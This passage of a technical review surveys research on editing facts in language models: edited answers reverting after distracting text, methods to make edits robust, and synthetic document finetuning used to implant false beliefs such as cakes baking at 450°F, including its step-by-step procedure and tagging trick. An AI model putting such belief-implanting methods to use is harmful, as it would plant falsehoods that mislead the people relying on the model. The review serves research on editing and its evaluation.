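A more basic problem with the counter-evidence is that the answer it supports isn't among the options. Suppose the edited model reads that Harding discovered 14 Irene and fully accepts this. It can still choose only Aubert, Hind or, in one version, "uncertain". If the two names are the only options, its choice doesn't show whether it took in the passage. When "uncertain" is offered, it is probably the best choice. The paper reports that this choice became much more common after counter-evidence and interprets the rise as "cognitive deadlock", but a model that responded to the evidence would produce the same rise. If Harding were an option, choosing it would show that the model had followed the evidence.

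### Editing the same fact again

The same paper tests whether an edited fact can be edited again. The first round taught the model the dataset's 1,000 answers. The second replaced them with false ones, such as Harding for Hind, and the third restored the first-round answers. Each cell below gives the share of questions on which the model chose that round's target, first with no passage and then after a passage supporting the target.

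| Editor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% / 93.5% | 56.6% / 93.8% | 56.8% / 96.0% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% / 89.1% | 8.4% / 87.4% | 27.8% / 89.7% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% / 88.9% | 8.0% / 85.8% | 34.2% / 88.8% |

The second round is hard to interpret because its targets were false. A model may choose a false answer less often than a true one regardless of earlier edits, and the paper gives no score for the unedited model on these targets. The third round is easier to compare with the first because it used the same targets. AlphaEdit's score was 22.6 points lower in the third round than in the first, RLEdit's was 14.1 points lower, and UltraEdit's was only 3.1 points lower.

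The paper attributes the loss to residues left by conflicting edits, but general damage from repeated editing could also explain it. Each model had received 3,000 edits by the third round, and the paper's own tests show that AlphaEdit degrades a model's general abilities as edits accumulate. Comparing these models with others that received 2,000 edits to unrelated facts before learning the targets would separate the two explanations.

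Models that had been re-edited could still be corrected by text in the prompt. In every round and with every editor, they chose the current target at least 85.8% of the time when given a supporting passage. The weights became harder to correct with another edit, but a passage in the prompt worked about as well as before. This helps anyone who plans to correct an edited model by giving it documents, but it also leaves the model vulnerable to bad ones.

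Resistance to irrelevant text was less stable. An irrelevant passage should not change the score, but it lowered AlphaEdit's from 56.6% to 28.0% after the second round and raised it from 56.8% to 64.6% after the third.

### Text that brings back the old answer

A passage can restore the old answer without containing any argument for it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one after certain preceding text. They used three kinds of text:

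- a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, of up to three sentences
- the old answer's name, repeated several times
- a question that mentions the old fact, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

In one example, an edit changes the model's answer for the headquarters of the Canadian network CTV from Toronto to London. The prompt first gives Toronto's population and its rank among North American cities. This text doesn't mention CTV, so the model should still answer "London". Unlike the travel guide in the first table, it gives no reason to revert to "Toronto".

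The next table shows how often Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer on edits from CounterFact.

| Editor | Summary of the old answer | Name repeated | Question about the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |

Xie and colleagues first made each edit with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept a case only if at least one of the three reverted. The dataset therefore consists of known failures, and these figures do not estimate how often edits fail in ordinary use. However, AlphaEdit and PMET, which were not used in the selection, also reverted on most of the same cases when the summary came first, so the weakness is evidently not limited to the editors used to find it. The ranking of the editors may not hold in general, since on Qwen2.5-14B MEMIT reverted slightly more often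 than AlphaEdit after a summary, in 74.2% of cases against 72.6%.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the edited model's internal vectors with and without the preceding text. At the last token of the subject's name, the text weakened the signal for the new answer in the early layers, but the old answer didn't overtake it there. The old answer gained its advantage in later layers, where some attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) brought it to the end of the prompt. Switching off the most active of these heads in a ROME-edited Llama lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so most of the lost probability went to other words.

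Xie and colleagues interpret the heads' output as the original knowledge resurfacing. The heads might instead be copying the old answer from the prompt, since all three kinds of text contain its name and attention heads can copy words. Replacing the summary of Toronto with one of Chicago would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then answered "Chicago", it would be copying a prominent city from the prompt, with little influence from the old fact. If the heads do copy from the prompt, switching them off might prevent false reversions, but it might also prevent proper ones when a passage contains real evidence.

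### Reversion in conversation

In an early study, *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) made 50 successful MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B, one at a time. GPT-4 then played a user who chatted with the edited model for up to five turns, asking about related matters without revealing the answer. Human annotators who read the transcripts found that in 38% of the conversations the model gave the new answer and later returned to the old one. In another 22% it rejected the new answer and settled on neither. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model became confused about the authorship after recalling that Dawkins is a biologist.

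Some of these reversions may have been sensible. If a model still contains the information that Dawkins is a biologist, that is some reason to reconsider the edited claim that he wrote *Misery*. The bare edit included no explanation that would reconcile the two.

Ma and colleagues also ran a larger test on CounterFact that separates added context from disagreement. The context was the subject's Wikipedia profile with the old answer removed. The disagreement came from two prompts that *The Anatomy of an Edit* later reused. The table gives accuracy for Llama 2 7B, with the share of answers containing the old answer in brackets.

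| Method | Plain question | After the subject's profile | After the user raises doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9% | 55.7% (26.3%) | 16.9% (40.7%) |
| MEMIT | 99.9% | 81.2% (14.5%) | 24.2% (33.9%) |
| IKE | 99.7% | 93.2% (8.2%) | 1.3% (49.3%) |

IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples. It was the most robust method when the prompt included extra context and the least robust when the user expressed doubt. One plausible reason is that a fact in the prompt competes directly with whatever the user says next. Averaging the two columns into one robustness score would hide this difference.

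The study gives one example of an unedited model keeping to a true answer under similar questioning. A single example can't show how often models keep to unedited facts when a user objects, so it is unclear how much of the edited models' tendency to back down is due to the edits.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models when they asked single questions about edited facts, without a long conversation. Some questions were direct, while others named both the old and the new answer and asked the model to elaborate. They counted how often the model stated the new answer and then denied it. Llama 3.1 8B did this in between 4.1% and 29.3% of its answers to direct questions, depending on the editor. Across both kinds of question, the figure was close to 30% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA. Adding an account of how the change came about reduced it to near zero for every editor.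 The edited models could therefore use evidence in favour of the new fact, but the experiment did not include credible evidence against it.

### Dated questions, retrieved documents and fiction

Few studies have tested the last two rows of the first table. The closest work on dates puts the date in the question. *PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimeConflict, a benchmark of 22,708 facts that changed on a known day. After an edit that makes Donald Trump the US president, a model should name Trump for the present but Joe Biden for 2023. Models edited with standard methods often name Trump for both.

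The cause lies in the keys. Let k<sub>new</sub> and k<sub>old</sub> be the keys at the end of the subject's name when the prompt mentions a recent date and an earlier one, and let ΔW be the change to the matrix. Then

$$\lVert \Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}} \rVert \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert \cdot \lVert k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

If the two keys are nearly equal, the edit has nearly the same effect for both dates. In Llama 3 8B, the subject's vectors under the two dates had a cosine of at least 0.97 in the layers that editing methods usually change. Huang and colleagues treat the difference as almost zero and conclude that no edit at this point can separate the dates. This is slightly too strong, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of that length. A large enough edit could use this difference to separate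 the dates, but it would probably disturb other facts. If the date comes after the subject's name, the keys are identical and no edit at that layer can separate the dates. Only later layers can then distinguish them, as with "not".

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, use time-stamped evidence about events in 2024 and 2025, such as changes in who was the world's richest person. Their benchmark compares editing with retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. It tests the two as alternative ways to update a model, so it doesn't test how an edited model responds when a retrieved report supersedes the edit.

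Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, does give documents to edited models, but asks about facts that nobody edited. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, he tested 174 other facts with four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's answer. The rest gave the same alternative answer, presented as a genuine update, as a plain false claim or as a false claim with unsupported authority. For a question q and passage c, he measured

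$$M(q,c) = \log P(\text{alternative} \mid q,c) - \log P(\text{remembered answer} \mid q,c)$$

This value is the logarithm of the odds in the Bayesian formula, with the alternative in place of Paris. A model that evaluates each case separately should have high values for some facts and low values for others. MEMIT edits shrank the spread of the values on plain false claims to 62% of its original size. Gentle finetuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, shrank it to 64%. Random weight changes of the same size as the LoRA edits left it at 98%.

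LoRA made the model less responsive to evidence in the prompt on the typical fact, and MEMIT made it too easily swayed, but both made its confidence a less reliable sign that it was right. Averaging over all the facts would partly hide this. LoRA also left the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, unchanged at 62.75%, so an ordinary check for damage would have missed the problem.

The passages labelled as genuine updates differed from the false ones only in how they presented the claim, so this part of the experiment tests sensitivity to framing more than to truth. Anand's retrieval test is closer to ordinary use. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after LoRA. Anand calls this a stress test, and real searches would seldom return the three kinds of document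 in equal numbers. Accuracy fell to 2.9% after AlphaEdit, but the model's MMLU score had also dropped to chance level. The edits had damaged the whole model, so we can learn little from this result about how it responds to evidence in particular.

No published test appears to have edited a fact into a model and then given the model a dated, credible document reporting that the fact later changed. There also seem to be no tests of edited models with fictional or hypothetical frames. Cohen and colleagues began their prompts with "Imagine that", but they used the phrase to give a new fact to an unedited model. It is not known whether a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can follow a story that puts it on the Moon, and then answer "Rome" once the story is over.

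## How can an edit keep the model responsive to later prompts?

Ordinary editing methods optimise the model's answer to a question that appears alone, or nearly alone, in the prompt, so their training includes no examples of how the implanted fact should interact with a distracting passage or a later report. Several newer methods add such examples, or penalise the model when two of its outputs or internal states differ. The choice of which outputs or states must match largely determines whether a method protects the edit from distraction, keeps the model open to evidence, or does neither.

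### Recall after distracting text

CHED, the benchmark from *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, pairs 21,782 CounterFact edits with distracting passages. One of the edits changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. For each edit, the researchers looked up the entities that Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer and the edit target. Rare names distracted the model more than common words did, so for each of the three they took the ten rarest linked entities and kept the five closest to it in meaning. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of up to 20 words around each one. One sentence for basketball states that FIBA, the sport's international federation, regulates international competitions. It doesn't mention Jordan, so the edited model should still answer "soccer" after reading it.

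The linked word accounts for nearly all of the effect of the preceding text. MEMIT's success rate was 73.2% when only words linked to the old answer came before the prompt, and 72.7% when full sentences did. The model is evidently reacting to an association, since a word on its own makes no claim.

The paper's editing method, CoRE, changes how MEMIT searches for the value v\*. MEMIT already runs the search after several short openings, but these start with words like "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE uses openings built from the subject, the old answer and the edit target. It also penalises differences between the model's internal vectors after different openings:

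$$L_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j} \lVert h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

Here h<sub>i</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> is the vector in layer ℓ after opening i, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if the vectors are the same for every opening.

The table gives results for 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the edit target and never mentions the old answer.

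| Text before the question | MEMIT | CoRE without the penalty | Full CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| Sentence with a word linked to the old answer | 72.7% | 80.1% | 83.1% |
| Sentence with the old answer itself | 46.4% | 49.8% | 55.4% |

The varied openings produced most of the improvement in resisting words linked to the old answer, and the penalty produced most of the improvement in resisting the old answer itself. Neither change harmed the model's general abilities. Distracting sentences had a stronger effect when they came from the user. In a separate test that checked the first ten tokens of each answer, moving sentences with words linked to the old answer into the user's turn lowered success from 86.5% to 73.9% for MEMIT and from 93.8% to 84.9% for CoRE.

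However, a method can score well on CHED even when its edits damage the model. EMMET beat CoRE on both kinds of sentence in the table, with 90.5% and 78.0%, but its edits cut the model's average on five general tests from 49.9% to 7.4%. *SUIT* (2025) reports that a later weight editor also outperforms its baselines on CHED, but that result alone doesn't show that the edits left the model's other abilities intact.

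After CoRE edits, the model attended less to words linked to the old answer and more to words linked to the edit target. The paper interprets this as better use of the helpful parts of the prompt. But the same pattern would appear if the model gave less weight to evidence against its edit. A true report that Jordan had gone back to basketball would probably contain many words linked to the old answer, such as "FIBA", and none of CHED's six kinds of sentence is meant to report such a change.

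### Facts that need their original passage

Recall can also fail when the prompt lacks the text that came before a fact in training. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on whole passages by ordinary next-token prediction, then asked about each fact separately. The later a fact came in its passage, the worse the models recalled it, with scores for overlap with the right answer falling by up to 56%. When the researchers put the earlier part of the passage before the question, leaving out the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. They call this dependence on earlier text Context Reliance. For example, a model might learn that Messi won the 2022 World Cup from a passage that opens with his date of birth, then fail to recall the win unless the prompt includes the date of birth.

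They also prove a theorem showing how this can happen in a simplified transformer that takes one training step on one sequence, with nearly all its attention on two earlier tokens. One token is relevant to the new answer and the other is incidental, like the date of birth. After the step, the model gives the new answer if both tokens are present. If the incidental token is missing, the model outputs something it already associated with the relevant one. This happens because the step links the new answer to the mixture of the two tokens, so the relevant token alone is only partly linked to it.

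Suppose the two tokens get equal attention, the relevant token's link to its old answer has a strength of 0.71, and the learning rate is 0.8. Under the proof's approximations, the new answer scores 0.80 and the old one 0.50 when both tokens are present, but the new answer scores only 0.57 to the old one's 0.71 when the relevant token appears alone. The paper calls Context Reliance an inherent consequence of gradient-based training. This claim is too strong because the theorem assumes a learning rate within a certain range. In this example, the new answer would score higher in both cases if the rate were above 1. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that real training takes many steps, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

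Two simple remedies failed. Splitting the passage into sentences left words like "he" with nothing to refer to and lowered scores for the facts at the beginning. Training on paraphrases lowered scores for facts at every position in the passage.

Their own remedy, COIN, compares two predictions at each position t in the passage. One, p<sub>t</sub>, uses all the text so far, and the other, r<sub>t</sub>, uses only the last k tokens:

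$$L_{\text{align}} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \text{KL}\big(p_t\,\big\|\,r_t\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. COIN adds this KL term to the usual training objective, along with a penalty on weight changes in directions the model uses heavily when processing ordinary text.

With plain finetuning, scores fell by 41.8% between the first fact in a passage and those after the sixth, compared with 22.9% for COIN. On MQuAKE, COIN scored 75.9%, plain finetuning 71.7% and ROME 42.0%, so most of the advantage over ROME came from finetuning on text rather than from COIN's new term. These scores are far above the MQuAKE scores reported earlier because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, and even the unedited model scored 29.2% on this measure.

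COIN addresses missing text, and the paper reports no test with text that contradicts the edit. Its extra term trains the model to make the same predictions from nearby words as from the whole passage. If the model also relied on nearby words in new, long documents, it could give too little weight to evidence that should change its answer but is far from the question.

### Adding edits for related facts

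In *K-Edit*, Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) try to improve indirect recall by making more edits. Suppose MEMIT has edited a model to name Rishi Sunak as the British Prime Minister. K-Edit looks Sunak up in a knowledge graph such as Wikidata, finds that his wife is Akshata Murty, and makes another edit so that the model completes "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with her name. It attaches this edit to the last token of "the United Kingdom Prime Minister", so the description gets its own key, which an edit to "the United Kingdom" alone doesn't provide.

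On MQuAKE's chained questions, K-Edit raised GPT-J's score from 8.1% with MEMIT alone to 14.5%, and Falcon-7B's from 5.9% to 11.1%. When Markowitz and colleagues removed the added edits that covered links tested by the questions, the scores fell to 11.5% and 8.2%, so about half the gain remained. Making the original and added edits to GPT-J together rather than in sequence gave only 12.6%, perhaps because "the United Kingdom Prime Minister" still led the model to the previous prime minister. All these scores are far below the unedited models' scores on the original questions.

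K-Edit doesn't directly address distraction, and it could make the model less responsive to evidence. After the added edit, the weights store "Akshata Murty" as the Prime Minister's spouse separately from the fact that Sunak holds the office. If a document in the prompt reports a new Prime Minister, both answers should change, but the added edit favours keeping Murty as the spouse. The paper doesn't test this, though it describes a similar conflict between edits. If one edit makes Bill Gates the owner of the LA Lakers, K-Edit adds that the team's owner was born in Seattle, even if another edit has changed Gates's birthplace to New York.

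### Learning from the model's own use of a prompt

A model usually uses a fact better when the fact is in its prompt. Context distillation trains the model to behave without a piece of text as it would with it. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the context c and the question q, while the student sees only the question. For an edit, c would state the new fact, and training would minimise

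$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, q)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big)\big]$$

where p<sub>0</sub> is the original model and θ stands for the student's weights. Learn the Inference applies a similar idea within a locate-then-edit search.

Snell and colleagues tried this on 34 facts from CounterFact with an 11-billion-parameter model. The share of paraphrases on which the student preferred the new answer rose from 34% to 79%, slightly above the teacher's 73%. But the student's score on neighbouring facts fell from 80% to 48%. The teacher scored only 58% on these because it applied the new fact too widely, and the student learned the same mistake. GPT-3 scored 75% on neighbouring facts with the same prompt, so a more capable teacher might avoid much of the drop.

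In-Context Editing combines distillation with ordinary finetuning. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, minimise

$$L = L_{\text{FT}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, q)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

L<sub>FT</sub> is the finetuning term, which rewards the edit target. The other term brings the model's output without the fact in the prompt closer to its output with the fact in the prompt. Qi and colleagues recompute the output with the fact as training proceeds, but hold it fixed within each step so that only the output without the fact is adjusted.

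On false facts implanted in Llama 2 7B, this method scored 73.5% on related questions, compared with 72.4% for the best finetuning baseline and 42.5% for ROME. It kept 45.9% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 40.8% for finetuning and 21.1% for ROME. The small gain over finetuning on related questions may depend on the choice of λ. On ZsRE, In-Context Editing scored 55.5% with λ = 1, just above finetuning's 54.5%, but between 50.7% and 52.1% at the four other values tested.

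#### Why a distribution might help

Distillation might also preserve prompt sensitivity better than finetuning on a single answer. Finetuning trains the model to give "Rome" a probability of 1, so it keeps pushing the model towards certainty. Distillation only trains the model to match the confidence it has when the fact is in its prompt.

Suppose the distilled model assigns 95% to "Rome" and 5% to "Paris", while the finetuned model assigns 99.99% to "Rome" and 0.01% to "Paris". Both models then read a document that is 200 times more likely to exist if the tower is in Paris than if it is in Rome. Under the Bayesian formula from the previous section, the probability of Paris rises to about 91% for the distilled model, but only to about 2% for the finetuned one.

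This is a hypothesis, and neither paper appears to test it. Language models don't necessarily combine their confidence with new evidence in this way. In-Context Editing also keeps the finetuning term, which rewards certainty. Even a student model that matches its teacher perfectly on the question alone hasn't been trained to answer when a document precedes the question.

A more direct approach would put the same document e in front of both teacher and student:

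$$\mathbb{E}_{e,q}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, e, q)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid e, q)\big)\big]$$

The framework of Snell and colleagues allows this, because developers can choose any inputs for the student. One of their experiments, on tasks rather than facts, suggests that the choice matters. The student had to learn to use a number in the prompt to tell which of four tasks to perform. When each number always came with the same kind of text in training, the student learned to rely on the text instead. It performed the task that suited the text with 68% accuracy when the number matched that task and 61% when it didn't. After training with the numbers and texts mixed, those accuracies were 70% and 16%, so the student had learned to use the number. Training an edited model on documents that sometimes change the right answer might likewise teach it to use such documents.

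The student would still inherit the teacher's weaknesses. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, models with the new fact in their prompt almost always abandoned it when the user expressed doubt. A student that copied them could respond to unsupported objections as well as to good evidence.

#### Who writes the training answers?

In the original form of distillation, the student trains on answers that the teacher generates. But in use, the student has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) therefore trains the student on answers it generates itself. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar method to teach a model about natural disasters in 2025. The paper's tests include indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

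Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, mix the two approaches. The student writes each answer, but the teacher supplies the next token wherever their predictions differ strongly. On articles about recent disasters, this method was as accurate as training on the student's own answers and used 38% fewer training tokens. After training on chemistry questions, the model's average on six general tests fell by 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 when the student wrote everything and 6.6 when the teacher did. These results provide little evidence about reversion, because the disasters happened after the model's original training and it had no old answers to return to.

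### Holding firm and updating

A model that gives the same answer after every possible text can't respond to evidence in any of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, give a bound that makes this limit precise. Averaged over questions, adding a text c can change the probability of any outcome by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid c, q)\big)\big]}$$

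They use the bound to show that training can stop a text from doing harm, but the same bound limits useful changes just as strictly. If training reduces the average divergence to 0.02, a text can change the probability of "Rome" by at most 10 percentage points on average, even if it contains good evidence. The limit applies only where the divergence is that small, so a model could still respond to texts unlike those in its training.

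Wang and colleagues distilled system prompts and task hints into models, then put the same text back into the prompt. In 8 of 14 settings, this made the models noticeably worse. In one navigation game, a model given the hints again lost 41.2% of the games it had won without them. Chance explains some of these reversals, because the models' moves were partly random, but the overall win rate also fell, from 63.8% to 52.6%.

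Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, trains the model so that its output with the text matches its output without it, the opposite of In-Context Editing. In 12 of the 14 settings, this reduced the share of correct answers or wins that the text overturned. But it also removed the benefit of useful text in another setting of the same game. Before anchoring, a smaller model won 86.5% of games with hints and 73.4% without them. After anchoring, it won 70.1% with them and 74.5% without. This is the most direct evidence for the trade-off, although the text consisted of hints rather than evidence about a fact, and each setting had only one training run.

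| Method | What training brings into agreement | Text added before the question in tests |
|---|---|---|
| CoRE | Internal vectors after different openings | Distracting sentences |
| COIN | Predictions from long and short stretches of a passage | No passage |
| K-Edit | The edit and facts linked to it | No passage |
| In-Context Editing | Outputs with and without the fact in the prompt | No passage |
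| No-Context Anchoring | Outputs with and without instructions or hints | The original instructions or hints |

None of these papers appears to test what happens when a credible document reports that the edited fact has since changed. Such a test should also cover unedited facts. Anand found that when the model had to choose between its memory and a passage, the error rate on the most confident quarter of its decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2% after 1,000 edits. The harm from MEMIT came from changing five layers in combination. Changing any one layer alone had almost no effect on how the model weighed passages, and leaving out any one of the five changes removed about half the harm. Editing fewer layers might therefore preserve the model's response to evidence, but it might also weaken the edits.

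A method could try to get both properties by penalising changes to the model's answer only after irrelevant text, and training the model to change its answer after good evidence. Someone would then have to sort texts into these two groups, which can be hard when the wording is similar. One of CHED's distracting sentences says that Jordan started playing basketball in high school. A sentence saying that he started playing basketball again last month would use nearly the same words, but it should change the answer.

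## Do facts taught through synthetic documents go deeper?

Most of the methods so far teach a fact through a sentence, a passage or a small set of questions. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses many kinds of text, to imitate how models learn ordinary facts. A model might therefore also use a fact taught this way to answer indirect questions, and respond to evidence about it as it would for an ordinary fact.

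### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Rowan Wang, Avery Griffin and colleagues published the procedure in April 2025, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, along with several tests of whether a model believes what it has been taught. Slocum and colleagues refined the procedure and added harder tests. One false fact they taught models is that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The training has five steps.

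1. A language model writes an account of a world in which the fact holds. In the cake world, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar and boiling water to the batter.
2. The model lists types of document, thinks of ideas within each type, and writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens.
3. It criticises and rewrites each document. Rewriting helps most when it brings a document into line with the account or makes it state the fact more directly. Making the document look more realistic matters much less.
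4. The developer puts the same short tag in front of every document and adds an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. The target model trains on the mixture by predicting each next token, except that the tag doesn't count towards the loss, the error that training reduces.

If g is the tag and x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>T</sub> are the tokens of a document, the loss for that document is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid g, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

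There is no term for g itself, so the model doesn't learn to write the tag, only what kind of text follows it.

The tag and the web pages are meant to stop the model from mentioning the fact when nobody asked about it. In one example, a model was trained on another false fact, that a committee of the US drug regulator voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked a general question about how the regulator assesses drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model used Relyvrio and its invented trial results as an illustration. This happens because every training document leads to the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by becoming more likely to raise that subject in general. The tag lets the model limit this tendency to text that follows the tag, which users never type. The web pages train it on text unrelated to the fact. Together they substantially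 reduced the unwanted mentions, though the trained models still raised the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Greater variety among the documents greatly improved indirect recall, as measured by questions that depended on the fact without asking for it. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different instructions the model writing them received. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original account. Variety made little difference to the results on direct questions, so a developer who checked only those would conclude that paraphrases were good enough.

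SDF is an expensive way to edit a fact. The false fact usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, whereas ROME needs only one sentence. Generating the full set of documents cost about $80 per fact.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts by how hard they thought each would be to implant.

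| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle: sounds plausible to a non-expert | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four |
| Event from before the end of the model's training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event from after the end of the training data | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

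The cake fact belongs to the egregious class. The last class is the least informative, because the model has no old answer to replace and often treated the false version as plausible before training on the synthetic documents. The paper's appendix also lists the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which really happened. Either the list gives the wrong version of that item or the experiment implanted a true fact.

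The researchers compared SDF with two other kinds of edit, a persuasive system prompt and AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit needs a subject, an old object and a new one, so they broke each account into single-sentence claims and rewrote every claim in that form. This worked badly for stories. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and if words are added to identify it, AlphaEdit's key reflects those words too. Making many rewrites of each claim brought no consistent improvement. The comparison therefore tests AlphaEdit on a task it wasn't designed for, and is weaker evidence of how it would compare with SDF on a fact as simple as the tower's location.

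### What follows if cakes bake at 450°F?

Three of the tests measure indirect recall. The cake fact shows how they differ.

| Test | Example | How the fact matters |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven | The program needs a temperature for cakes |
| Causal implication | Describe heat-safety procedures for a commercial bakery | Hotter ovens call for stricter precautions |
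| Fermi estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Hotter ovens may wear out sooner |

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation built from several guessed quantities, so the fact can be some steps away from the final number. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, compared each response with descriptions of the true and false versions of the fact and judged which version it fitted better.

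SDF and the system prompt both did well on all three tests. The main exception was egregious facts in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF models also answered in line with the implanted fact when the researchers asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents were in English. By contrast, ROME and MEMIT edits rarely carried over between Chinese and English in the tests by Qin and colleagues.

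SDF passes the kind of test that weight edits usually fail, but on these tests it has no clear advantage over stating the fact in the prompt. Even a high score doesn't measure how often the fact changed an answer, because the judge looks for signs of belief in the text and drops ambiguous responses.

One set of published responses illustrates the problem. The implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence, and the task was to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. The estimate was $66 million from the SDF model and $23 million from the prompted model. The prompted model's response gave the Fibonacci effect as a reason for interest in such programmes, but its estimate was almost the same as the AlphaEdit model's $23.4 million, and the paper labels the AlphaEdit response as not using the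 fact. Single estimates vary too much for these three numbers to prove anything. Repeating each estimate many times and comparing the results with the unedited model's would show whether the fact affects the estimate or is only mentioned in the response.

### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

The difference between SDF and prompting appears when somebody challenges the fact. Slocum and colleagues tried this in several ways.

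- A system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.
- The researchers showed the model a passage that agreed with the implanted fact and asked it to find what was false.
- Over four turns of debate, Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions and tried to change the model's mind.

The warning lowered the SDF models' scores only slightly, while the prompted models often went back to the true answer. In the critique and the debate, SDF models again kept most of their implanted facts. Some models used details from the training documents to try to persuade the opponent.

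Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, an open model trained to reason before it answers, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or forcing it to continue. No method consistently weakened the facts. In one case the model wrote that 350°F is common advice, but after nearly 1,000 tokens it still chose the implanted 450°F. Models switched between the implanted and true answers within a single piece of reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning gives models little practice in questioning what they already believe, so a model trained to question its beliefs could behave differently.

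Egregious facts were much more fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the law, it identified the law as false. The model still had the old knowledge, and the wording of the request determined which version it used. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained nearly 60% of the variation in most of the later scores. The Eiffel Tower's location is very well known, so an edit to it would probably hold up less well than the average SDF result suggests.

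### Is resistance a sign of depth?

A model might hold on to an implanted fact in a debate either because the fact is well connected to the rest of its knowledge or because training has made it insensitive to arguments on the subject. The score is the same in both cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked is essentially the same problem as finding out what any other model believes. This suggests using an ordinary fact, attacked in the same way, as a control.

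Slocum and colleagues appear to report no such control for the debate, which would mean arguing to the unedited Llama that cakes don't bake at 350°F. Without it, we don't know whether an SDF model is harder to argue out of 450°F than an ordinary model is to argue out of the truth.

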